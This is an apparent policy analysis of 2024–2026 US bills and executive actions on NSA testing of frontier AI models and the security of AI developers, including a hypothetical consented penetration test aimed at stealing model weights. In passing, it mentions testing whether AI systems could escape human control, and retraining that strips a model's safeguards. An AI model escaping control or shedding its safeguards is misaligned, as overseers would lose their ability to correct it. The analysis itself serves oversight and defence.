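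Five Republicans, including Cotton, published additional views supporting keeping intelligence agencies out of purely domestic matters. They highlighted Section 609, which would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Section 701 uses that definition, so the intelligence shared in the pilot would have to concern foreign threats. If an employee planned to leak a model's weights without any foreign involvement, the company and the police would handle it.

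### Where the bills stand

S. 4615 went onto the Senate calendar the day the committee approved it. The House's own intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 9624, is dated 9 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 20 July, the last action BillTrack50 lists.

That bill would expand the center's role, but the committee's summary mentions neither a test-bed nor a pilot for AI companies. Much of the rest of its AI agenda concerns the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. The bill would create a chief AI officer for them and "significantly" increase funding for their access to frontier models, although the unclassified text gives no further details of the increase, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

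Even so, the Senate's provisions are in a better position than the test-bed was in 2024, when the House committee's bill had no provisions on the center. Both committees now favour a larger role for the center and more sharing of information about AI threats. Their agreement probably helps the pilot more than the test-bed, which the Senate committee has approved twice before but which has never become law. Warner has also included a similar pilot in S. 5061, his 2026 bill on compulsory access to models.

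Both intelligence bills will probably become law only as part of the defence authorization act. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of that act by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. The Senate's version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4784), has four divisions as reported from committee. They cover the Defense Department, military construction, energy programs and funding tables, and none is for intelligence.

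As of early December 2026, Sections 701, 704 and 710 do not appear to be in the defence bill. That could change quickly, because negotiators often add intelligence provisions late. One of the eight divisions in the final defence act of December 2025 contained that year's entire intelligence authorization, including Section 6601. If negotiators do the same this year, they could include any of the three sections, correct their errors or leave them out again. The sections expire on 3 January 2027 unless they become law in the defence act or a separate intelligence bill.

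## Warner's 2026 bill: compulsory access to models before release

On 21 July 2026, two months after the Senate Intelligence Committee approved S. 4615, Mark Warner introduced S. 5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require a company to give the AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. Under S. 4615, developers could decline to take part in the test-bed and the pilot.

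The bill was part of an AI package that also covered data centers, jobs and consumer protection. In his prepared speech, quoted in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, Warner argued that the worst national security failures often happen when officials recognise a threat but don't act until after a crisis. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner promises a "mandatory secure testing environment". Access would be mandatory, but a company could release a model before the center finished testing it.

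### Which models count

The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by the computing power used to train it. The definition covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" a strong ability to do things that seriously endanger the country's security, its economic security, or the health or safety of the public.

A definition based on capability won't go out of date as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. But a company would find it harder to know whether its model is covered, especially because the definition includes the words "could be modified". People can often retrain a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse, so the company would have to guess what a skilled outsider might do with it.

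A start-up might combine models from different developers, for example in a security tool that sends some tasks to one model and some to another. If the tool counts as a frontier model, the start-up would have to hand over weights it has never had. The bill doesn't define "provider", so the start-up would have no obvious way to avoid this requirement.

A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop a way to determine which capabilities meet the definition. The heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies, and sponsor all the members for top-secret clearances. Members couldn't vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers, which could keep company experts out of many decisions about the threshold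 for meeting the definition.

The bill would not expressly let the board declare that a particular model counts. A provider would have to apply the board's work to its own model, and NIST's director could later disagree.

The board would also write best practices for developers, including recommendations on cybersecurity and ways to measure the risk from employees with access to AI systems. This part of the bill deals most directly with a developer's own security, but companies would not have to follow the practices.

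NIST would also keep a registry of frontier models available to the public. Providers would have to register each model before release, though they could contest the requirement. The daily fine would apply only to failure to give access, so a provider that gave access but never registered would face no specific penalty.

The bill's timetable needs work because the duties to give access and to register have no starting date, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law. The Commerce secretary, however, would have 90 days to set up the board, which would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law, and NIST would have 90 days to create the registry. In the first few months, a provider might have to apply the definition without any official tests and register its model before NIST had created the registry.

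### What the center would receive

If S. 5061 were in force, a company planning to release a frontier model on 1 March 2027 would have to give the center access to the model by 8 February, including the weights, configuration files and software needed to run it. Warner's 2024 bill, by contrast, required vendors' consent and left open whether researchers would get the weights.

It is less clear whether companies would have to send the NSA a copy of the weights. The bill requires "access" to them, which a company might provide on its own computers, under guard. The law firm King & Spalding seems to expect companies to send the files. Its *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets".

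The duty begins only when a company plans to introduce a model "into interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without telling the center. This matters because a foreign state may want to steal an unreleased model more than any model on sale. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would have no duty to the center until shortly before its first release. The bill also doesn't define when an updated model counts as a new one, which is a serious gap because developers update their models often.

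### Who else could use the test-bed

S. 5061 would open the center's test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and banks. An electricity company could use it to test whether an unreleased model can break into a copy of its control system, and then fix any weakness before criminals or foreign hackers get the model. This is a good reason for a waiting period even if the center never finds a flaw in the model itself.

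Companies that develop or maintain computer systems for these operators could also take part. That description fits Microsoft and Google, which also train their own models. Under S. 4615, a developer could refuse to let a competitor study its model, but S. 5061 doesn't require the developer's consent. The director could exclude competitors through the test-bed's terms of use, but developers would want the law to require that.

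Three weeks is also very little time for the center, outside researchers and infrastructure operators to do all this work. King & Spalding point out that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the testing takes longer than 21 days. The company could presumably release the model anyway.

### The fine and the seven days to comply

If NIST's director determined that a provider had released a model without giving the required access, the director would notify the Attorney General, who would enforce the law. The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, with no maximum. A company that released a model without giving access and kept it available for 30 days would therefore face a fine of at least $3 million. That minimum would be small for a developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

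Before starting a case, the Attorney General would have to notify the provider and allow it seven calendar days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A provider that did so in time would presumably pay nothing, even for the days when the model was on sale. This would let a company release a model first and hand it over only if caught.

But withdrawing a model could be much more expensive than the minimum fine. Customers might have built products on it, and the company would probably have to wait another 21 days before releasing it again, so some companies might prefer to pay the fine. A developer that had published a model's weights for anyone to download couldn't comply, because it couldn't get the copies back.

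### Is the center's guidance a condition of release?

The test-bed provisions require the NSA's director to share "voluntary security guidance" informed by testing before release. Although the guidance is called voluntary, the fine for failing to give access applies to each day a model is available "without having obtained" it. It is unclear whether a company that has given access must still wait for the guidance before releasing its model.

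Under Warner's 2026 bill, a company that gives access on time probably owes no fine, even if the NSA never sends it any guidance, because the penalty applies to "whoever violates" the duty to give access. King & Spalding also concludes that the bill requires neither government approval before release nor any changes in response to testing, and calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

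For a company that has missed the deadline, though, the size of the fine depends on when the guidance arrives. Suppose it releases the model on 1 March, gives the center access on 11 March and keeps the model on sale. If the guidance arrives on 30 April, the model has been available without guidance for 60 days, and the minimum fine is $6 million. Most of that sum would come from the time the NSA took to issue the guidance, for which the bill sets no deadline.

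The rule can also be too lenient. If the company gives access on 18 February, ten days late, and the guidance arrives before 1 March, the company has broken the law, but on a literal reading its fine is zero because it never had the model available without guidance.

Warner may have meant to fine companies that skip the process, and to treat the guidance as proof that a company had completed it. The bill could do this more clearly by ending the fine on the day the company gives access. As written, a cautious company might wait for the guidance even after meeting its duty, in case the Attorney General reads the law differently. The NSA could then delay a release by not issuing the guidance.

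If officials did treat the guidance as permission, they would also invite a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. Courts generally expect licensing schemes for speech to provide prompt decisions and quick judicial review. S. 5061 provides for neither, which is another reason to read it as not requiring a licence.

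### A narrower pilot for sharing intelligence

Section 7 is titled "Security of artificial intelligence systems and laboratories", but its text doesn't mention laboratories. It would have CISA bring companies and experts together to develop best practices on supply-chain risks, including theft and sabotage by foreign states. It would also create a three-year pilot for sharing intelligence, with many of the same rules as the one in S. 4615.

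Warner's version would be open to more companies. Each participant would have to be a "United States person", a term that federal law commonly uses for companies as well as individuals, so the pilot avoids S. 4615's problem with citizenship. It would also need a federal department or agency as a customer, though not necessarily one in defence or intelligence. Anthropic could qualify through a contract with a civilian agency, whatever happened in its dispute with the Pentagon.

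But companies could do less with the intelligence under S. 5061, which lets them use it only to stop foreign activity against the supply chains for training and maintaining models "procured by the Federal Government". If the NSA warned a developer that hackers were after its next model, which the government hadn't bought, the developer might have no right to use the warning to protect it. S. 4615 has no such restriction. S. 5061 also requires the director's permission for any disclosure of the intelligence, while S. 4615 lets participants share it with each other and with intelligence agencies.

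Section 7 ends by barring lawsuits against participants for sharing information with the government or each other under the section. This might encourage companies to report attacks. But the bar covers only the sharing, so a customer could still sue over the poor security that let the attackers in.

Two provisions of the section also conflict. CISA must encourage best practices, but "any mechanism established under this section" may not establish best practices for developing or deploying AI. Warner presumably meant the ban to cover only the intelligence-sharing pilot, which is where the same rule appears in S. 4615.

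### How the bill compares with the president's order

Seven weeks before Warner introduced S. 5061, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on voluntary early access to models. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers. The director also works with the Treasury, CISA and others on a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and on a voluntary framework for access.

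The White House order identifies the recipient of the models only as "the Federal Government" and doesn't mention the AI Security Center. S. 5061 would give the center a clear legal role.

| | Executive Order 14409 | S. 5061 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" | At least 21 days before release into commerce |
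| Relevant dangers | Advanced cyber capabilities | Risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| Who decides which models count | The NSA's director | The provider at first, using the board's tests; NIST can find a violation |
| Weights | Not mentioned | Included |
| Protection for the model in government hands | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, intellectual-property and use requirements | A "secure environment" for the test-bed and limits on publication |
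| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day |

The two waiting periods aren't directly comparable. The order's 30 days are a maximum and end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, which may be weeks before the public gets it. Warner's 21 days are a minimum, and they might also have to come before a limited preview for paying customers if the preview counts as introducing the model into commerce.

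The difference in safeguards is more surprising. The order promises protection against leaks, insiders and improper use to developers that volunteer a model. S. 5061 would give much less protection to developers that have to hand over their weights, even though they couldn't refuse if they thought the NSA's security was inadequate. Warner could easily fix this by copying the order's list of protections into the bill.

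The main argument for compulsion is that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. Just Security argues that the main flaw in Trump's order is that its voluntary regime can't bind an unwilling developer. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly. A statute like S. 5061 would give compulsory reviews a stable legal basis, which a president probably can't do alone. Lawfare doubts that the Defense Production Act, the emergency law behind Biden's testing rules, would provide one.

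### What the government does in practice

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted two AI models without relying on it. The Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

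On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the broader launch came only after the administration had approved it. It argues that a company which had just seen Anthropic lose two models could hardly treat such a request as voluntary. This is a plausible inference about OpenAI's motives. The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

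The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, found in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still secret in mid-October, which left outsiders unsure even which models it covered. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework.

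Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to do well or badly on it. But Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the government should at least publish which kinds of capability bring a model under the framework, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA's director decides. Developers could use that information without learning the test questions.

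The NSA's role seems to be larger than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or explain what legal power officials used, so it is hard to know how often the NSA's view is decisive. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain each agency's role, including the NSA's, and called for a statutory framework.

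S. 5061 would supply part of that framework by making access a legal duty with a fixed minimum period. But the bill wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls as it did in June, so a company could give the center its weights on time, receive helpful guidance and still have to withdraw the model.

### Should a spy agency hold the weights?

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and protects American ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would help with both. S. 5061 doesn't expressly limit what the NSA may do with a model after testing it or how long the agency may keep the weights. The center could perhaps pass the model to the NSA's hackers, who could retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. However, a court might read the section's title, which refers to testing, as a limit on the model's use.

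The NSA can buy access to models without the bill, but a company that sells a model can refuse or set conditions, as Anthropic tried to do over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Compulsory access to the weights could make those conditions worthless. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing the center to use the weights only for testing and requiring it to delete them afterwards. Outsiders would struggle to check that the NSA had obeyed, but the intelligence committees could ask for audits.

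The NSA may also want to keep secret the useful flaws it finds in a model. S. 5061 would require guidance informed by the tests, but not the disclosure of every flaw. The bill's review of the government's disclosure process could help with this. That review would involve all the participating agencies, whereas the one in S. 4615 would involve only the NSA's director.

Theft is another risk, because a spy who got into an office that handled every American frontier model could steal them all. The NSA has lost important secrets before. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of its documents in 2013, and a group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing its hacking tools in 2016. The agency may protect weights better than most start-ups do, but its copy would still add to the risk because the developer keeps its own. Testing the weights on the developer's premises would avoid most of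 the added risk, and the bill's wording seems to allow it.

Congress could instead give the job to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no spying mission. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST already has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden crisis over encryption. That may be true of classified work on hacking and codes, but the bill also covers dangers to public health, where the NSA has no special expertise. As a sensible compromise, NIST's center could hold the weights and NSA specialists could test them there.

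### The pause in cryptography research

A dispute that became public in December 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the NSA's two missions. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei reports that it's unclear whether they all did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who say all three companies paused at the NSA's request. One source says Anthropic paused in October, and both say Google paused in November.

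The sources also said the NSA was considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look for the agency at significant code-breaking findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Access to models before release would let the NSA warn the public quickly about a dangerous weakness, or exploit it before anyone else knew. There is some recent evidence that the agency would warn the public. On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. But one disclosure doesn't show what else the NSA knows, or what it would do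 with a weakness that only it had found.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the government's right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the work anyway. His argument is strong for mathematics, which anyone can rediscover. But a delay could still help if it gives banks and software companies time to switch to stronger encryption. The pause also hinders defence, because the same researchers might otherwise be looking for weaknesses that need fixing. And if the government classifies the work, some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results.

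S. 5061 would not have prevented this dispute. It would require companies to give access only to models they release, and a company can do dangerous research with a model it never releases. The bill also covers only models, not research findings.

### Prospects after the November elections

The Senate referred S. 5061 to its Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026). FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. There is no sign that the committee had taken up the bill by early December, and it will expire on 3 January 2027. King & Spalding thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before then.

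Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A Democratic majority would decide which bills the Commerce Committee takes up, and the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, now Warner, would normally become its chair.

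That makes a new version of S. 5061 much more likely to get a hearing, but not necessarily to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Warner would probably need Republican support, and Trump could veto the bill. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in Transformer, says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need the president's signature. Trump's order rejects compulsory clearance, though his administration's conduct suggests he has no deep objection to examining models before release. He might object more to sharing that power with a board that includes outside experts.

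Democrats may disagree among themselves too. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to address the risks of frontier models but fears that this administration would abuse secret powers over them. It recommends compulsory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model. S. 5061 gives the NSA no power to block a release, which should ease that concern, but it would still give model weights, the most valuable files in the industry, to an agency that answers to Trump until January 2029. Democrats who share these fears will probably want limits on how the NSA can use the weights before they vote for the bill.

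According to King & Spalding, leading AI companies have proposed a competing approach, in which an industry body would oversee safety standards. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has reportedly discussed the idea with the companies. Republicans who dislike a legal duty to hand over model weights might prefer it.

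Warner could try to move his proposal through the intelligence bill, as he did with the center's charter in 2024. The voluntary test-bed and the pilot have already followed that route into S. 4615. Compulsory access would be harder to add because it regulates private companies. It therefore falls largely under the Commerce Committee, whose support Warner would probably need.

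## Whether any of these texts would let the NSA test a developer's defences

No text that Congress has enacted or considered expressly requires or permits the NSA to test an AI developer's defences. Section 6601, the guidance law of December 2025, comes closest. It probably lets the center try to break into a developer's network if the developer agrees and the results help the center write its guidance, but it does not require such tests.

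The table compares what the NSA would examine under each text, whether it would have to act, and whether the company could refuse.

| Text | What the NSA would examine | Must the NSA act? | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research test-bed in S. 4230 (2024), S. 2342 (2025) and Section 704 of S. 4615 (2026) | AI models | Yes, it must offer the test-bed | Yes |
| Section 6504 (law, 2024) | Techniques for attacking AI systems | It must write guidance; other functions are optional | Yes |
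| H.R. 3919 and Section 411 of H.R. 5167 (2025) | Weaknesses in AI data centers and among developers | Yes, it must write the playbook and visit facilities | Yes |
| S. 3202 (2025) | Weaknesses in AI technologies and their supply chain | Yes, it must write guidance and visit facilities | Yes |
| Section 6601 (law, 2025) | Weaknesses in advanced AI technologies | It must write guidance; working with companies is optional | Yes |
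| Section 701 of S. 4615 (2026) | Foreign threats to AI companies | It must run the pilot, but chooses what to share | Yes |
| S. 5061 (2026) | Frontier models, including their weights | Yes, it must offer the test-bed and share guidance | No, but the duty covers only the model |

S. 5061 is the only text that would compel a company to do anything, and it would require the company to give access to a model. The texts that deal with a company's own weaknesses would leave it free to refuse.

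### The clauses that come closest

The U.S. House bill, H.R. 3919, has the wording most favorable to testing. It tells the NSA to look at potential vulnerabilities in AI data centers and "among advanced AI developers", and an attempted break-in is one way to find them. But the NSA could also meet this requirement by reading security policies and listing what might go wrong at a typical company. A test finds actual weaknesses at one company, such as an old server that still accepts a former employee's password, and a playbook for the whole industry wouldn't obviously include those. Josh Gottheimer's office says the bill directs the NSA to "proactively identify and mitigate threats", but the bill requires only written strategies.

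Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to identify vulnerabilities in "advanced artificial intelligence technologies". Because the section focuses on theft, this probably covers the companies' networks as well as their models, though "technologies" could be read to mean only the models. But a duty to identify vulnerabilities doesn't include a power to enter those networks, so the NSA would still need the company's permission.

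The facility visits in H.R. 3919 and its U.S. Senate companion, S. 3202, are a weaker basis for testing, because a company that agrees to a visit has not agreed to have its defences tested. But both bills introduce the visits, interviews and roundtables with "including by", so the list isn't complete and the director could propose a test as another form of engagement. The stated purpose of the engagement counts against this, since it is to assess the capabilities of advanced AI systems. Neither bill uses the word "voluntary", but a developer could refuse a test as freely as it could refuse a visit.

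Voluntary collaboration under Section 6601 is more useful. The text in AGORA lets the director work with companies on "model safety and security" while developing the guidance. If a developer invited the center to attack the storage system that holds its weights, and the center used what it learned in its guidance, that would fit the wording reasonably well. An annual check from which the center learned nothing new would be harder to justify, but this probably isn't much of an obstacle, since the director may update the guidance "from time to time" and could say that each test informs the next edition.

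The catch-all function in Section 6504 is narrower than it looks. Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. In the original list, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, those items were writing guidance and promoting secure practices. Breaking into a company's network is rather different from either, even if it serves the same purpose.

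The catch-all in section 6504 lets the director assign the center, an office inside the NSA, anything the NSA may lawfully do, but it probably doesn't expand the NSA's powers. Whether the center could test a developer's defences under the catch-all therefore depends on the NSA's other legal authority.

### Could a developer use the test-bed or the pilot?

The test-bed is for studying models, but a developer could provide more than a model. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024, S. 4230, refers to vendors that voluntarily provided "models and associated resources". Those resources could include a copy of the software that guards the weights, which researchers could attack without endangering the real system. This would reveal flaws in the software's design, but not the everyday mistakes that spies often rely on, such as a wrong setting or an engineer who answers a fake message, because a copy in a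 laboratory doesn't have them.

Warner's U.S. Senate bill of 2026, S. 5061, would let infrastructure operators, such as banks and power companies, use the test-bed to test their own defences against an attacking AI model. The bill uses the general federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health. A large cloud company would probably qualify. A developer whose models run in hospitals and banks could argue that it qualifies too, and then bring in a copy of its own network to test. Warner probably didn't have this in mind, and the test would not cover the developer's buildings or staff.

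The intelligence-sharing pilot in the Senate Intelligence Committee's S. 4615 could lead to testing indirectly. Section 701 limits any sharing mechanism to passing on information, and expressly does not authorise new collection of intelligence on Americans. But the director may set entry criteria based on a company's "cybersecurity and information security maturity", and could ask applicants for the results of a recent penetration test, which is an obvious way to measure that. The company might hire private testers, in which case the NSA would only read their report.

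### What existing law allows

The NSA's authority is clearest over national security systems. National Security Directive 42, a presidential directive of 1990, made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of these systems, responsible for examining government systems and evaluating their vulnerability to foreign exploitation. Federal law counts some systems that contractors operate for an agency as national security systems. If a developer runs a classified version of its model for the military, the network it uses for that work may qualify.

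The developer's ordinary research network is not one, even though the same company owns both. This is a serious gap because a spy would find the newest weights on the research network.

The NSA already offers companies with defence business the free automated penetration tests described in the first section, so a developer with a Defense Department contract can presumably ask for one now. These tests cover only part of what a foreign state might try, but they are an important precedent because they show that the NSA considers it lawful to attack a private company's network with its consent, at least when the company handles military business or information.

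Developers without defence contracts could go to CISA instead, since federal law lets it give technical assistance to private organisations that request it. In 2022 CISA carried out a red-team assessment of a large critical infrastructure organisation at its request, and it published an account in February 2023. The testers got in by sending tailored fake emails to staff, then moved between the organisation's sites undetected. A second login check stopped them from reaching one of the most sensitive systems.

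That is close to what a developer would need. The government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so a developer would have a good case for asking. CISA can refuse requests, though, and it has lost many staff since early 2025. It also knows less than the NSA about how foreign intelligence services work. The NSA could help with that, because Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic rules for American intelligence agencies, lets them lend technical knowledge and experts to other federal agencies. A test led by CISA with a few NSA specialists may be the easiest to arrange under present law.

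Any of these tests would be a crime without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation or go beyond the authorisation they have. The owner's consent therefore makes a penetration test legal, but testers who go outside the agreed systems can lose that protection.

The act has an exception for "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The exception applies only to activity that is already lawful for some other reason, so it can protect an NSA employee from prosecution but doesn't give the NSA the authority to test a company's defences. The constitutional limits on government searches would also still apply, and consent is the simplest way to satisfy them.

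### A developer asks the center to steal its weights

Suppose a developer with no defence business asks the center to find out whether a foreign intelligence service could steal its newest model. The developer trains the model on computers rented from a cloud company, leases its office, and pays another firm to manage its employees' logins.

The center would need consent from several parties, since each can give permission only for what it controls:

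| Who must consent | What the consent would cover |
|---|---|
| The developer | Its own accounts, files, work devices and leased rooms |
| The cloud host | Its data centers, its control software and the hardware that customers share |
| The login firm and other suppliers | Their own systems |
| The landlord | Shared parts of the office building, such as the lobby |
| Individual employees | Personal phones, private accounts and home networks |

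The cloud host is the most important of these after the developer. Large cloud companies generally let customers run penetration tests on the systems they rent, but not on the shared infrastructure underneath, where an attack could affect other customers. If the host refused to allow more than that, the center could test only the developer's side. A foreign intelligence service might attack the host's control software or bribe one of its technicians, so a good result on the developer's side alone could make the weights look safer than they are.

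A mistake about who can consent to a test can get the testers arrested. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its courthouses. Police arrested two of the firm's employees inside the Dallas County courthouse at night and charged them with burglary. The state had authorised the work, but the county owned the building, and its sheriff didn't accept that the state could give permission to break in. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. An NSA team in a data center could face the same problem if the tenant had agreed to the test but the building's owner had not.

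Once everyone had agreed, a senior officer of the developer would sign a document listing the dates, the permitted methods, the systems off limits and a phone number for stopping the test. Only a few people at the company should know about the test in advance, since it is partly meant to check whether the security team notices.

The testers could try to take a file of random numbers instead of the real weights. The company could store this file beside the weights, under the same protection. It should be the same size as the weights because a large transfer takes time and should set off alarms. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. An intruder copying it out at 100 megabits a second, slowly enough to blend in with other traffic, would need about 22 hours. The test would show whether anyone noticed during that time.

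Employees are harder to test than computers. With the developer's consent, the center could send fake messages to work accounts to see who gave up a password. Offering an engineer a fake bribe would be much riskier, because an employee who accepted could lose their job over a crime the government invented. The company could learn much the same thing by counting the people who can copy the weights without a second person's approval.

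The developer would also have to protect its customers. Its servers may hold their private conversations with the model, and federal law restricts access to stored communications. The agreement should forbid the testers from opening those conversations and require the NSA to delete any it copied by accident.

The NSA would be reluctant to use its best techniques in such a test, because the company's logs might record them and someone could later steal the logs. The center would more likely imitate methods that foreign services already use. If the testers succeeded, the company would know it had a serious problem, but if they failed, it would know only that it could resist those methods on those dates.

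None of the NSA bills would settle whether the NSA could pass the report on such a test to a regulator, or whether a journalist could obtain it under freedom of information law. S. 4615 would protect information from public disclosure, but only if a company shares it under Section 701.

### Does the NSA need explicit authority?

The case against a new law is that nobody has shown the NSA needs one. It already tests defence contractors with their consent, and Section 6601 and the catch-all leave room for related work. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also mentions joint red-team exercises with AI companies. If these exercises would test the companies and not just their models, the memorandum is some evidence that government lawyers think such tests are legal. A company that wants to be tested quickly can also hire private testers, who need no authority from Congress.

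A new statute could do some harm. If Congress expressly allowed the NSA to test AI developers' defences, a lawyer might argue that the agency had previously lacked the power to do so, which would raise doubts about its authority to help other companies.

The case for a new law is that a developer can consent to a break-in, but it can't give the NSA a new function. Federal agencies may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it. Testing a defence contractor clearly serves the Defense Department. Testing a company that sells only to the public serves national security less directly, and a cautious NSA lawyer might want a clearer legal basis for it than a clause about writing guidance.

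Congressional investigations in the 1970s revealed that the NSA had spied on Americans, and the Snowden leaks renewed suspicion of the agency in 2013. Because of this history, the NSA may well turn down legal but unfamiliar work inside the United States, especially if it involves breaking into a company that holds millions of people's private conversations.

The defence act that contains Section 6601 also forbids the defence secretary to eliminate certain "cyber assessment capabilities or red teams" without first sending Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those teams help test the Pentagon's own programs. The lack of similar wording in Section 6601 is fairly weak evidence that Congress did not want the NSA to test AI companies, since different committees wrote the two sections and there is no sign that either considered the question.

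*Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, from Senator Kelly's office, suggests that the NSA's main problem is a lack of direction. If so, an instruction to write guidance might be enough to get it started. But a developer that wants a test also needs the NSA to have testers available, and none of the bills would require that.

The NSA probably doesn't need new authority for a single test of a willing developer, particularly one with a defence contract. It would need more explicit authority to offer regular tests to every important developer. The main benefits of a statute would be practical. It could fund the tests, set the order in which companies are tested and limit how the NSA uses what it finds. A short clause could do most of this. It would let the center test a developer on request, with written consent from everyone whose systems the test would touch,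 and would bar the government from using the results against the company or for intelligence collection.

Such a clause would not help with developers that refuse testing. Congress could make testing compulsory, but an agency that broke into a company's network without its consent would face much stronger constitutional objections, and the company would have strong reason to hide its weaknesses. Requiring developers to be tested by an independent firm would be easier to defend.

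### Bills that give security duties to other agencies

Some members of Congress have proposed stronger duties for developers but put other departments in charge. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models. Developers would have had to follow cybersecurity standards and report how they did so. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the reporting procedures could also include "ways for the Office to verify such implementation".

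That wording is closer to testing a company's defences than anything in the NSA bills, because attempting a break-in is one way to verify that security measures work, though the office could equally have checked paperwork. The bill uses the term "red-teaming", but defines it as testing a model for harmful outputs and other flaws. The NSA would have had a supporting role as one of eight named bodies with which the office had to coordinate. Each would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill expired two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

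The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Energy Department run a compulsory testing program. Developers would have to supply information on request, which could include their code and model weights, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The program would examine what advanced AI systems might do, such as escape human control. Like S. 5061, the bill would compel companies to provide access to their models but would not require tests of whether anyone could steal them.

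The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), relies on private auditors. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it was following the framework.

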